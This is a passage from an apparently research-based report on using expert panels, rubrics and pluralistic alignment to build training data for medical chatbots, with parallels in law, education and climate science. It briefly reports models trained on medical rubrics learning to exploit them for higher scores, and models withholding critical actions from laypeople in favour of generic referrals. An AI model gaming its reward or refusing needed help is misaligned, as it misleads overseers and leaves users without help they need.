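| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 to fit physicians' votes | 46.9 | 21.2 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 |
| Generated from the 119 principles | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 |

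This favours rubrics, but the comparison is imperfect because the demonstrations and rubrics covered different questions, and the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than doctors. A more useful comparison is between the physicians' rubrics and those generated from the principles, which did about equally well on the same 7,034 questions. Each principle is in effect a short written policy, so policies can produce rubrics as good for training as ones that doctors revised individually. The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench, but the model trained on the unrevised drafts scored higher on a separate test of safety and ethics (85.3 against 81.7).

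Rubrics also have problems. The model that graded replies for Lyu and colleagues agreed with a stronger grader on only 87.6% of criteria. Longer replies also tend to score better. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compared concise, normal and detailed replies from two models on 406 cases, and both models earned more points when they wrote more.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on medical rubrics learned to exploit them, raising their scores without a matching improvement in their answers. The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where more than a fifth of the criteria describe things a reply should not contain. This is another reason for a panel to include penalties in its rubric. *RubricsTree* (2026) reduces noise by training only on criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. This makes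 the reward more reliable, but it removes the contested questions, which are the reason a developer would want a panel.

A policy can be written as a flowchart instead of prose. Dou and colleagues wrote doctors' preferences as flowcharts, turned these into rules for choosing between two replies, and found that the resulting model made more accurate diagnoses. A flowchart suits the PSA conversation because the next step depends on what the man says about his family and symptoms.

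On this evidence, the developer should treat the panel's record as the master copy and derive the policy, rubrics and demonstrations from it. The policy can cover behaviour that many questions share, and the rubrics can cover the facts and the dangerous mistakes. A few demonstrations per question are probably enough to show the tone.

### What the panel would cost

No one has published the cost of such a panel, so the hours in this estimate are assumptions. They are for one question in a batch of about 12, with a recent systematic review already available and six demonstrations to write:

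| Task | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, rate and summarise the evidence | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Read the summary and rate | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Discuss and rate again, with a moderator | 13 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Write the record | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Write six demonstrations and a rubric | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Check them from outside | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Organise the work | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **84** |

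Lyu and colleagues paid their 111 physicians $24 an hour. At that rate, the panel's decision would cost about $2,000. Ant Group, a Chinese company, led their project, and American specialists would expect far more. At an assumed $200 an hour, the decision would cost $16,800. One expert who writes a single reply in half an hour would cost $12 or $100 at the same rates. The panel takes 168 times as many hours as an expert writing one reply, or 28 times as many if the expert writes all six.

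Real guidelines suggest that 84 hours is low. The 35 participants in the Dutch infertility project spent 4,497 hours on five guidelines, or about 900 hours per guideline. The American oncology panels answered four or five questions per guideline, and if the Dutch guidelines had each covered five, that would be about 180 hours per question. However, the Dutch groups searched and reviewed the literature themselves and wrote complete guidelines.

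Published costs vary widely. *When is good, good enough?* puts the direct cost of an American guideline at up to $200,000, or $40,000 per question for a guideline with five questions. *A cluster randomized controlled trial comparing three methods of disseminating practice guidelines*, from 2006, gives a figure of up to $1 million for national agencies. Panellists often volunteer, so direct costs may not include most of their time. The easiest way for a developer to save money is to choose questions that already have a good review. If reviewers had to start from scratch, their work could easily cost more than everything else in the table.

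### When reuse pays for the panel

The cost per example falls quickly if a language model generates further examples from the panel's record. Suppose physicians check 5% of these, at five minutes each, and everyone earns $200 an hour. Leaving out the cost of computing, each example costs:

| | 6 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes every reply | $100 | $100 | $100 |
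| An expert writes six, a model generates the rest | $100 | $1.43 | $0.89 |
| A panel decides, a model generates the rest | $2,800 | $17.63 | $2.51 |

At about 170 examples, reusing a panel's decision becomes cheaper than having an expert write every reply. But a developer can also reuse a single expert's decision, and that will always cost less, so the panel is worth paying for only if its decision is better than the single expert's.

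How much better it has to be depends on how many people get the answer. For the same six demonstrations, the panel costs $16,200 more than the expert. Let *d* be the reduction in the chance that the decision is wrong, *n* the number of conversations it affects, and *L* the average harm from a wrong answer, in dollars. The panel repays its extra cost if

*d* × *n* × *L* > $16,200.

If the panel makes a wrong decision five percentage points less likely, *n* × *L* has to exceed $324,000. That works out to an average harm of 33 cents per wrong answer over a million conversations, or $324 over 1,000. A common question about cancer screening would easily exceed the threshold, but a rare question with mild consequences wouldn't. The weak point in this calculation is *d*, because nobody has measured how much more often a panel is right than one good expert about what a chatbot should say. If any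 doctor would know the answer, *d* is close to zero and the panel isn't worth paying for.

Ten thousand examples about PSA testing would also be far more than a model needs. Lyu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on more distinct questions worked better than repeating fewer questions. A panel's ruling on PSA testing applies to one test, but its rule for presenting a conditional recommendation also applies to mammograms, lung scans and many other decisions. Lyu and colleagues matched an average of about 23 principles to each question, so across the 16,872 additional questions, each principle helped shape more than 3,000 rubrics on average. The panel's time is best spent on general rules and the few specific questions that many people ask. Because mistakes in general rules spread just as widely, outsiders should test each rule on several conditions before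 the developer generates anything from it.

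## What should a model say when the panel splits or the evidence is weak?

Only two of the 12 panellists dissented in the example of the man of 60, but many panels will divide more evenly. Suppose ten panellists consider a healthy man of 70 who asks whether to carry on having PSA tests. Six would advise him to continue and four would advise him to stop. A developer could turn those votes into training data in at least five ways:

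| Approach | What the man might read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the majority view | "Yes, keep having the test." | He never learns that four of the ten disagreed |
| Teach a cautious default | "Please ask your doctor." | He gets no help with the decision |
| Present the main views with their support | "Most of the experts would continue, but a large minority would stop, because…" | A poorly supported view can look respectable |
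| Match the answer to his values | "If you'd hate to have treatment you didn't need, stopping makes sense." | The model may misjudge what he wants |
| Train on the spread of judgements | "Continue" in six replies out of ten, "stop" in four | His advice depends on chance |

Developers often teach the majority view without deciding to. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that the usual training on human preferences fits a model to the average preference and treats differences between people as noise. Like any majority vote, this makes sense only if the question has a right answer, and there is no right answer to how much a 70-year-old man should mind incontinence.

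The case for a cautious default is that a model can't examine anyone and a needless referral usually does less harm than false reassurance, but caution can also do harm. *IatroBench* (2026) scores replies for the harm they could do through what they say and what they omit, and it separates real answers from generic referrals and refusals. Models scored 13.1 percentage points lower on including critical actions that conflict with safety rules when the question came from a layperson instead of a physician. Their scores for other critical actions hardly changed. The size of the harm is less certain, because the two AI judges gave identical scores only half the time (a kappa of 0.20), though their scores were nearly always within a point of each other. A panel that prefers "ask your doctor" should therefore rate it like any other reply, including what happens to people who have no doctor.

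### Three kinds of pluralism

The other three approaches come from research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models reflect the variety of human values. Sorensen and colleagues give each a definition:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
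- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as "I want to avoid surgery above all".
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last of these as *P*(M)(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*(H)(*y* | *x*, *g*). This means the probability that the model M gives answer *y* to question *x* should be close to the probability that humans H in group *g* give it. The human probability is only an estimate. If six of ten experts vote to continue, the share of all suitable experts who would advise the man to continue could plausibly be from 31% to 83%.

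The three kinds of pluralism also need different tests. *VISPA* (2026), which presents a method for steering models towards particular values, tested all three on a health benchmark. It measured how many relevant values a reply covered, how accurately the model followed a requested value, and how far the distribution of its answers was from the distribution of human answers. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

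### Learning the spread without drawing advice from it

A developer can train a model on the panel's split by replacing the single label with the proportions of the vote, which researchers call a soft label. Suppose six of ten panellists vote "continue", and let *q* be the probability the model gives to that answer. Training on the majority label minimises −log *q*, which pushes *q* towards 1. Training on all ten votes minimises −(0.6 log *q* + 0.4 log(1 − *q*)), which is lowest when *q* is 0.6.

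A competition called Learning With Disagreements tests two versions of this idea. One task is to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other is to predict the label a particular annotator would choose, given examples of that person's earlier choices (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). The items are everyday language problems, such as whether two questions mean the same thing. The organisers write in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) that researchers still need to work out how best to score predictions on rating scales and whether modelling individual annotators is useful. Fewer researchers have tried to change what a chatbot tells people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found few papers that try to match a model's output to a distribution of human values.

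Knowing how experts are split helps a model give medical advice, but the model shouldn't choose its recommendation at random in proportion to that split. A model that has learned the 60:40 split can tell the man that experts are divided. If it picks at random instead, two identical men can get opposite advice, and neither learns why. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating or surveying populations, and accept that randomness is undesirable where a developer needs tight control.

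Current models seem to do neither. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 50 cases, each offering two medically reasonable options that favour different values. Twenty-five physicians chose one option per case, and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Twelve models answered each case ten times. The researchers measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 when all answers match and 1 when they split evenly. The median was 0.855 for the physicians, equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7, and 0 for 11 of the 12 models. The models were also no more likely to vary their answers on cases that divided the physicians.

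This comparison is a little unfair because it sets 25 people against one model. A single physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent. The cases also didn't allow asking a question or postponing the decision, both of which a chatbot can do. But patients see many physicians, whereas millions may use the same model. Chandak and colleagues warn that one model could spread its priorities to all of them, even if those priorities are within the normal range for doctors, as most models' were.

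In *The Judgment Paradox*, Phan (2026) argues for keeping every expert's judgement and the reason for it. Five experts would first judge a reply alone, then comment anonymously on each other's reasoning, explaining agreement as well as disagreement. The records would then show whether a three-to-two split was over style or between experts who put accuracy first and experts who put safety first. Phan would use these records to write demonstrations with suitably uncertain wording, because reinforcement learning tends to reward confident answers. Nobody has tested the proposal. Collecting reasons takes more work than collecting votes, but a panel run as the last section describes would collect them anyway.

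### Giving credit for minority answers

Medical schools also have to mark students on questions that divide experts. Script concordance testing, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) describe in *Script Concordance Tests*, gives partial credit for answers that fewer experts chose. Each question describes a case, names an option a doctor is considering, and adds a new finding. The student rates how strongly the finding counts for or against the option, on a scale from −2 to +2. An experienced panel answers the same questions beforehand, without discussing them. The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

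Suppose a doctor is considering a PSA test for a man of 60 and then learns that his father had prostate cancer at 58. A panel of ten might answer like this:

| The test becomes | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, useless | 0 | 0 |
| −1, less useful | 0 | 0 |
| 0, neither more nor less useful | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| +1, useful | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| +2, very useful | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The panellists would average (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.76, so a score well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning. But this score is a bad reward for teaching a model about disagreement. A model that answers in the panel's proportions scores 0.76 on average, while one that always answers +1 scores 1, so reinforcement learning would teach the model to give the most common answer.

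Fournier and colleagues recommend about 15 panellists for important exams and say that panels of fewer than ten give less reliable results. *ER-Reason* (2025), a test of emergency medicine for language models, uses the same format but with three physicians, because their time is scarce. If the three physicians choose three different answers, the standard formula gives each answer full credit. Fournier and colleagues also warn that questions on which the panel disagrees very widely add mostly noise. The method therefore works better when the panel disagrees moderately about how to interpret a finding than when it splits into two camps.

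McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 750 such questions from ten datasets and compared their scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMed Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They chose the ends of the scale too often and frequently treated a new finding as relevant when it should have changed nothing.

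The summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible, but the top-scoring model, o3, is a reasoning model. Another reasoning model, o1-preview, did score lower than GPT-4o in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study. Part of the gap between models and doctors may also come from the scoring. Lineberry and colleagues (2013) criticised script concordance tests because candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, so a model that knows the medicine but favours extreme answers will lose points. All these models are now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 questions in a set of tests for 61 models, including GPT-5.2, but its main ranking combines 19 tests and so doesn't show which models handle uncertainty best.

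At the St. Gallen breast cancer conference, specialists vote on questions that trials haven't settled. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) put 81 of the 2025 questions to four models. The models chose the panel's most popular answer 75–100% of the time when the panel was nearly unanimous, but less than half the time when it was divided. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* reports a similar pattern for three older models, with 84–88% agreement on questions where at least 80% of the experts agreed and 54–59% on the rest.

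Both results sound worse for the models than they are. If the most popular answer got 45% of the votes, a panellist picked at random would match it only 45% of the time. Oseledchyk, an oncologist, reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two of the four models matched the panel, and judged that the models had missed or misread evidence in 18, given a defensible alternative in 14, and made a sound point that the panel had underweighted in eight. One reviewer's opinion isn't conclusive, but if it is roughly right, a developer who penalised every departure from the majority would penalise good reasoning more often than bad.

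### Two clinicians and a suicidal user

All the options have to be judged differently when the decision isn't the user's to make. For example, a user might write that they have been having suicidal thoughts for weeks. One clinician would direct them to crisis services at once, while another would keep them talking first, because a person who confides and gets a phone number in return may close the chat.

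The panel should first check whether the two clinicians are picturing the same person. If the user has a plan and means to act on it tonight, both would probably want emergency help immediately. They may also disagree about how many people leave when a reply opens with a crisis line, which a developer could measure. Even if they agree on all of this, the first may think that even a small risk of death outweighs the loss of trust, while the second gives more weight to trust and to the person's own choice. Chandak and colleagues include a similar case, in which a physician must hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. By their labels, holding the patient serves the patient's interests and prevents harm but violates autonomy and justice. Physicians and models were both sharply divided.

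The two clinicians might rate four possible replies like this, on the 1 to 9 scale where 7 or more means appropriate. The ratings are invented:

| Reply | First clinician | Second clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the crisis line and ends there | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Listens and asks questions, with no crisis line | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Expresses sympathy and says a helpline "might be worth considering at some point" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
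| Asks about immediate danger, gives the crisis line, and keeps talking | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The third reply is what averaging the two positions would produce, and neither clinician would accept it. It is too vague to get anyone to a crisis service and too perfunctory to keep them talking. The fourth keeps what each clinician considers essential:

> I'm really glad you told me. Are you in danger of acting on these thoughts right now? If you are, call 911, or call or text 988, the crisis line. You can use 988 at any hour, even if you just need to talk. I'd also like to hear more about what these past weeks have been like.

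Ordinary preference data might not identify this reply. If the two clinicians compare the first, second and fourth replies in pairs, they have different favourites and split one to one on every pair. A reward model would then give all three replies the same score, although one clinician finds the first unacceptable and the other rejects the second. Comparisons don't record which replies people could accept, so it would be better to ask for ratings of acceptability and choose the reply whose lowest rating is highest.

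Presenting both views suits the PSA question but would be a terrible answer here, because someone in distress doesn't need to read that clinicians disagree about how to talk to them. Matching the user's values helps only in part. The model can ask whether they'd rather talk or get practical help, but their answer shouldn't decide whether it includes the crisis line at all. Giving only a phone number is the cautious default, but it isn't neutral because it follows the first clinician's view.

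Sometimes no reply can satisfy every clinician on the panel. If a developer could alert emergency services without the user's consent, for example, it would have to decide whether to do so, and either choice would overrule one of the clinicians. The panel can then vote, but the developer should publish the rule and the objections to it.

### How guideline panels handle a split

Guideline panels have rules for deciding when a split is too wide to make a recommendation. Jaeschke and colleagues (2008) proposed a voting rule for GRADE panels that can't reach consensus. Members vote for or against a treatment, strongly or weakly, or express no preference. The panel makes a recommendation only if at least half of the members favour one side and fewer than 20% favour the other. The recommendation is strong only if at least 70% vote for a strong one. Under this rule, the six-to-four vote on the man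 of 70 would produce no recommendation. If one of the four opponents switched sides and two expressed no preference, the vote would be seven to one, and the panel could make a conditional recommendation.

Panellists who favour the same option but with different confidence can agree on a text if the recommendation is conditional. The model's reply should say which option the panel favours, explain what would lead someone to choose differently, and ask the user about those factors.

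Members who can't accept the text may publish a dissent. In 2014, the American panel originally appointed to write the eighth Joint National Committee report on high blood pressure advised treating people aged 60 and over only once their systolic pressure reached 150, rather than the usual 140. Five of the 17 members objected in *Evidence Supporting a Systolic Blood Pressure Goal of Less Than 150 mm Hg in Patients Aged 60 Years or Older: The Minority View* (Wright and colleagues, 2014). They had reviewed the same trials as their colleagues, but argued mainly that relaxing a target for people at high risk should require evidence at least as strong as tightening it would.

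The following year, a large trial called SPRINT compared a target blood pressure below 120 with one below 140 in people aged 50 and over at raised cardiovascular risk. The lower target reduced deaths and the combined rate of serious cardiovascular events, mainly through less heart failure and fewer cardiovascular deaths. SPRINT didn't compare 140 with 150, so it couldn't settle the panel's dispute, but it made the higher threshold harder to defend. A model trained in 2014 on only the majority's text would have had no information that the advice was contested.

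A panel can also decline to recommend anything. In 2023, the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded that it had too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening all adults for suicide risk. That statement covers routine questions to people who show no signs of risk, so it gives no reason to hold back when someone has disclosed suicidal thoughts. Training data should distinguish "we can't tell" from "don't do it", because a model could easily mistake the first for the second.

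For a woman of 70 with a systolic pressure of 142, the three outcomes might lead to these replies:

| Panel's decision | What the reply could say |
|---|---|
| Conditional recommendation for treatment | "I'd lean towards treatment, but it's reasonable to wait if you've had falls or dizziness. Have you?" |
| Recommendation against treatment, with a published dissent | "The panel advises waiting until 150. Five of its 17 members disagreed, because they thought the evidence too weak to relax the old limit of 140." |
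| No recommendation | "There isn't enough good evidence to say whether treatment would help you. Here is what we do know, and what other people in your position consider." |

The second reply should include the dissenters' reason as well as their number, so that she can ask her doctor whether that reason applies to her. She can't do much with "five out of 17" alone.

### Words for doubt

The wording of a reply has to keep certainty and strength apart, as GRADE does:

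| | Firm advice | Advice that depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence** | "Stop smoking. It will lower your risk of a heart attack." | "This drug prevents about two migraines a month. Is that worth some drowsiness to you?" |
| **Weak evidence** | "Crushing chest pain can be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." | "Screening may prevent a few deaths, but we're not sure how many. Some men choose it and others don't." |

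The advice about chest pain shouldn't begin with a comment on the lack of trials. The comment would be accurate, but it could delay the reader.

Guideline writers usually signal strength with verbs, such as "recommend" for strong advice and "suggest" for conditional advice, but readers don't reliably notice the difference. Lomotan and colleagues (2010), in *How "Should" We Write Guideline Recommendations?*, surveyed people in health services and found that "must" conveyed the most obligation and "may" the least, with wide overlap among the terms in between. A randomised trial by Akl and colleagues (2012), *"Might" or "Suggest"?*, found no wording clearly best at conveying strength. If professionals can't tell "suggest" from "recommend", patients probably can't either. A plain statement such as "Some men choose it and others don't" is longer but harder to misread.

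Words for probability have the same problem. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from climate reports in which "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%. Readers tended to estimate a much lower probability, even when they had the official definitions, and their estimates were closer when the number appeared next to the phrase. GRADE's "likely" and "may" describe confidence in an estimate, so they don't correspond to exact percentages that could be printed beside them. A reply can still give the size of the effect as a number and explain the doubt in a sentence: "about 2 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the true figure could be as low as 1 or as high as 3."

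Developers may worry that admitting doubt makes people trust a reply less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. The study tested news-style facts such as unemployment figures, so someone would need to repeat the experiment with medical advice from a chatbot.

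### When a second view misleads

Presenting several views can make near-consensus look like a dispute. Sorensen and colleagues call this false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. That helps but may not be enough. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts were on each side of various issues. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling strong consensus from real division than those who saw only the counts.

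A developer can reduce the danger by separating disputes about facts from disputes about values. If one panellist in ten believes that vaccines cause autism, the reply should leave that view out, because large studies have tested it and found no link. If one in ten accepts the evidence but would give more weight to a side effect, the reply could mention that view, because some patients will share it. A fixed cut-off, such as mentioning any view with 20% support, would treat these two dissents alike, and its results would depend on who sat on the panel.

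İyigün and colleagues concluded from their spinal surgery study that models don't reliably tell contested items from endorsed ones, so developers need to take that information from the panel's record. To check whether the replies convey it, developers could show each reply to laypeople, ask them to guess what share of experts hold each view, and compare the guesses with the panel's votes. If readers of the reply to the man of 60 guess 50:50 when the panel split ten to two, the reply gives the minority too much space. A reply gives the minority too little if readers guess that everyone agrees when the vote was six to four.

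## Can the method work in law, education and other fields with few trials?

A medical guideline panel does two separate jobs. It grades the evidence, which requires studies of what happened to people who did or didn't have a treatment. It also reaches agreement by fixed rules, which requires only people who know the subject. A developer who wants to use the method for legal or teaching questions has to ask which of the two jobs is possible there. Four existing projects do something similar, with very different amounts of research to draw on:

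| | Studies of outcomes | How people reach agreement | How the conclusion reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements of US law | hardly any | scholars draft, then a council and the members vote | a rule in the present tense |
| What Works Clearinghouse guides for teachers | some, unevenly spread | a small panel meets several times | a recommendation with one of four levels of evidence |
| Reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel | many observations and models | teams of authors discuss the research | a finding with a level of confidence or a probability |
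| Mental health first aid guidelines | few | Delphi panels rate statements | a list of things to say and do |

### Court decisions in place of trials

Courts in each US state develop much of their own law on contracts, accidents and property, so they can answer the same question differently. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars founded in 1923, publishes Restatements, which set out an area of this law as a series of clear rules. In *Capturing the Voice of The American Law Institute*, its handbook for drafters, the American Law Institute (2015) describes four steps:

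1. Find out how most courts have decided the question.
2. Look for a trend. If 30 states have gone one way, but the 20 that considered the question most recently went the other way, the count alone is misleading.
3. Ask which rule fits best with the rest of the law.
4. Ask which rule is more desirable. Social science can help here.

Only the last step resembles what GRADE does, and the handbook has no scale for it. The other steps use court decisions and existing law as evidence. This works better than polling doctors about a drug would, because court decisions partly make the law, while doctors' agreement has no effect on whether the drug works. If every court in a state enforces a rule, it is the rule there.

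At the American Law Institute, a law professor usually writes the draft and specialist advisers comment on it. The council and then the members have to approve it, and anything the members reject goes back to the drafter, according to the institute's *Project Life Cycle*. Members can send written comments before they debate and vote, but they don't first rate the draft privately, as panelists do in the RAND/UCLA method.

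Each rule in the American Law Institute's Restatements must be worded as existing law. In the Restatement of contracts, a person's power to accept an offer "is terminated" when either side dies. "Shall be terminated" would sound like a statute, and "should be terminated" would leave readers unsure whether the rule is already law. Each rule comes with an explanatory comment and notes on the sources for and against it. A panel would keep a similar record for a developer, but the Institute doesn't vote on the notes, so the account of the opposing cases is the drafter's own.

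When a Restatement departs from the majority rule, the drafter must say so and explain why. Critics still object to such departures, and an association of insurers argued that adopting a minority rule contradicts the whole purpose of a Restatement. Revesz (2019), writing as the Institute's director in *The Debate Over the Role of Restatements*, replied that the minority rule is the law in the states that have it. Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas also criticised one rule in a 2015 case, and Thomas wrote that it lacked support in the law. Revesz defends the rule as a pattern that the drafters found in cases with consistent results but unclear reasoning. Scalia went further and warned courts against relying on modern Restatements without closer examination, as Balganesh (2022) recounts in *Relying on Restatements*.

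A developer doesn't need to resolve this dispute, but the training data should record whether a rule is settled everywhere, followed by most states, or preferred by the Institute.

### Fifty states and two sides

A user might ask, "Can my old boss stop me from working for a competitor?" In most US states, a court may enforce an agreement not to compete if the restriction is reasonable. In California, such agreements are almost always void. The Institute's handbook tells drafters to treat the states, in general, as a single jurisdiction. That helps a judge who is looking for the best rule, but an answer written that way could lead a Californian to turn down a job unnecessarily.

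The missing state is reducible uncertainty, like the father's age at diagnosis in the PSA example, so the reply can ask for it:

> Which state do you work in, and did you sign an agreement not to compete? In California, it would almost certainly be void. In most other states, a court may enforce it if it's reasonable, so it matters how long it lasts, which area it covers and what kind of work it rules out.

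The former employer may ask the same model the same question. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, but a lawyer represents one side against another. The model should give both users the same account of the law but different advice. It should advise the employee to look for reasons a court might refuse to enforce the agreement, and the employer to write a narrower one next time. A panel would therefore have to approve two replies. It should include both lawyers who usually act for workers and lawyers who usually act for companies, since they may disagree about what is reasonable, as surgeons and other doctors disagree about operations.

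The Institute's rules on conflicts of interest are looser than those for medical guidelines. Drafters may keep outside clients, because the Institute doesn't pay them enough to forbid it. But they must disclose possible conflicts and can't use an example that resembles their own pending case. Members who know that a client could benefit materially from a decision must disclose this but needn't name the client. The Institute of Medicine's standards limit people with conflicts to a minority of the guideline panel and bar them from chairing it.

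Outsiders still suspect that interests shape the Restatements. State attorneys general objected to a draft on consumer contracts, and the three people who wrote it replied that critics had misunderstood the rules. The Jenkins Law Library reports that members debated the draft for hours at an annual meeting and ran out of time for a final vote. They approved a revised version in 2022. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and so has its own interests, lists objections to the copyright Restatement in *ALI Copyright Restatement Project*. It also notes that the Institute has no formal legal authority, though judges often cite its work.

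### Teaching, where some trials exist

Education has enough trials for a version of GRADE. The What Works Clearinghouse, part of the research arm of the US Department of Education, reviews studies of teaching methods and publishes practice guides. A panel of about five researchers, policymakers and practitioners meets several times to weigh the evidence and write the recommendations, according to the EBP Society. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), in its *Procedures and Standards Handbook*, then gives each recommendation one of four levels, which in simplified form are:

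| Level of evidence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | positive effects in the most rigorous studies, at several sites, with at least 350 people |
| Moderate | positive effects at several sites, either in rigorous studies with 20 to 349 people or in weaker but acceptable ones with at least 350 |
| Promising | positive effects in acceptable studies, but at one site or with too few people |
| Demonstrates a rationale | no acceptable studies showing a benefit; the panel relies on theory or reasonable extrapolation |

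The levels rate the evidence for a recommendation but not the recommendation's strength. The guides also set no minimal important difference, so any favourable, statistically significant effect counts as positive. In a simple trial that divides 350 pupils into two equal groups, an effect must reach about 0.21 standard deviations to be significant, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. With 20,000 pupils, an effect of 0.03 is enough, and it would move the same pupil only to the 51st. Real trials often assign whole classes, which raises both thresholds. A recommendation could therefore have strong evidence behind it but help pupils very little. A model that learns from these guides should give the size of the effect along with the level of evidence.

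Many recommendations have little evidence to support them. In the satirical column *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*, Hess complains that two of the three recommendations in a guide to teaching algebra rest on "minimal evidence", and that much of the other advice is common sense. The complaint is fair if a guide's main purpose is to report research. For training data, weak recommendations are usable as long as the reply makes clear how little evidence there is: "Experts advise saying 'subtract 3 from both sides' instead of 'move the 3 across', but they found no good studies showing that it helps."

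The choice of topics is a bigger problem for a developer. The Clearinghouse plans a guide only when at least two distinct approaches to a topic have some supporting evidence. Hess notes that teachers will find nothing in the guides on how much homework to set or how often to give quizzes. Chatbot users will ask about these topics anyway, and structured consensus would be most useful for questions like these.

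Running more trials also hasn't guaranteed that schools use the results. Tyler and Drew (2026) write in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* that a research society asked its members in early 2025 for examples of federally funded studies that had made a real impact on schools, and that there weren't really any.

The society was looking for examples because the government was dismantling the institute that runs the Clearinghouse. *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by the US government's auditors, GAO, finds that 170 of the institute's 192 staff had left by January 2026 and that the Department of Education had terminated 108 contracts. The department has since reversed some of the cuts, as Lieberman (2026) reports in *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows*. The Clearinghouse still reviews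 studies, and Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026) counts 271 between October and February. But the newest guide on its *Practice Guides* page dates from December 2024. A developer who relies on a public body's guides needs a plan in case the body stops updating them.

### Evidence and agreement as separate scales

GRADE rates how far to trust the evidence, but not how far experts agree about it. The IPCC, which assesses published climate research, considers both. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, but confidence should be higher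 when the evidence is stronger and experts agree more.

If the authors can also put a probability on a finding, they use fixed terms. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" means at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Authors mustn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. That rule would suit language models well, since "it's 50:50" and "nobody has studied this" call for different decisions.

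The two scales give a developer a simple way to word replies in fields with uneven research:

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited evidence** | "Hardly anyone has tested this, and experts disagree." | "Experts advise this from experience, but hardly anyone has tested it." |
| **Robust evidence** | "There are many good studies, but experts read them differently." | "This is well established." |

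The top right cell needs care because the experts may all have overlooked the same thing. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before discussion, much as members of a RAND/UCLA panel do. Authors should also publish a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding.

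Even with these instructions, the scale has been hard to use. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scale inconsistently in the main report that came after the instructions, and that the distinctions between its parts remain unclear. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so the IPCC can avoid some difficult cases, while a chatbot can't choose its questions that way.

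### Who counts as an expert on psychosis?

Mental health first aid guidelines tell ordinary people how to help someone in distress until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. They are a closer model for a chatbot than most clinical guidelines because a first aider, like a chatbot, has to find the right words without being able to diagnose or prescribe. Trials of individual phrases are scarce, so researchers rely on Delphi panels. For *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for psychosis for Brazil*, Scotti Requena, Loch and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 health professionals and 24 people who had experienced psychosis. The panelists rated possible actions over two rounds, starting with 403 statements.

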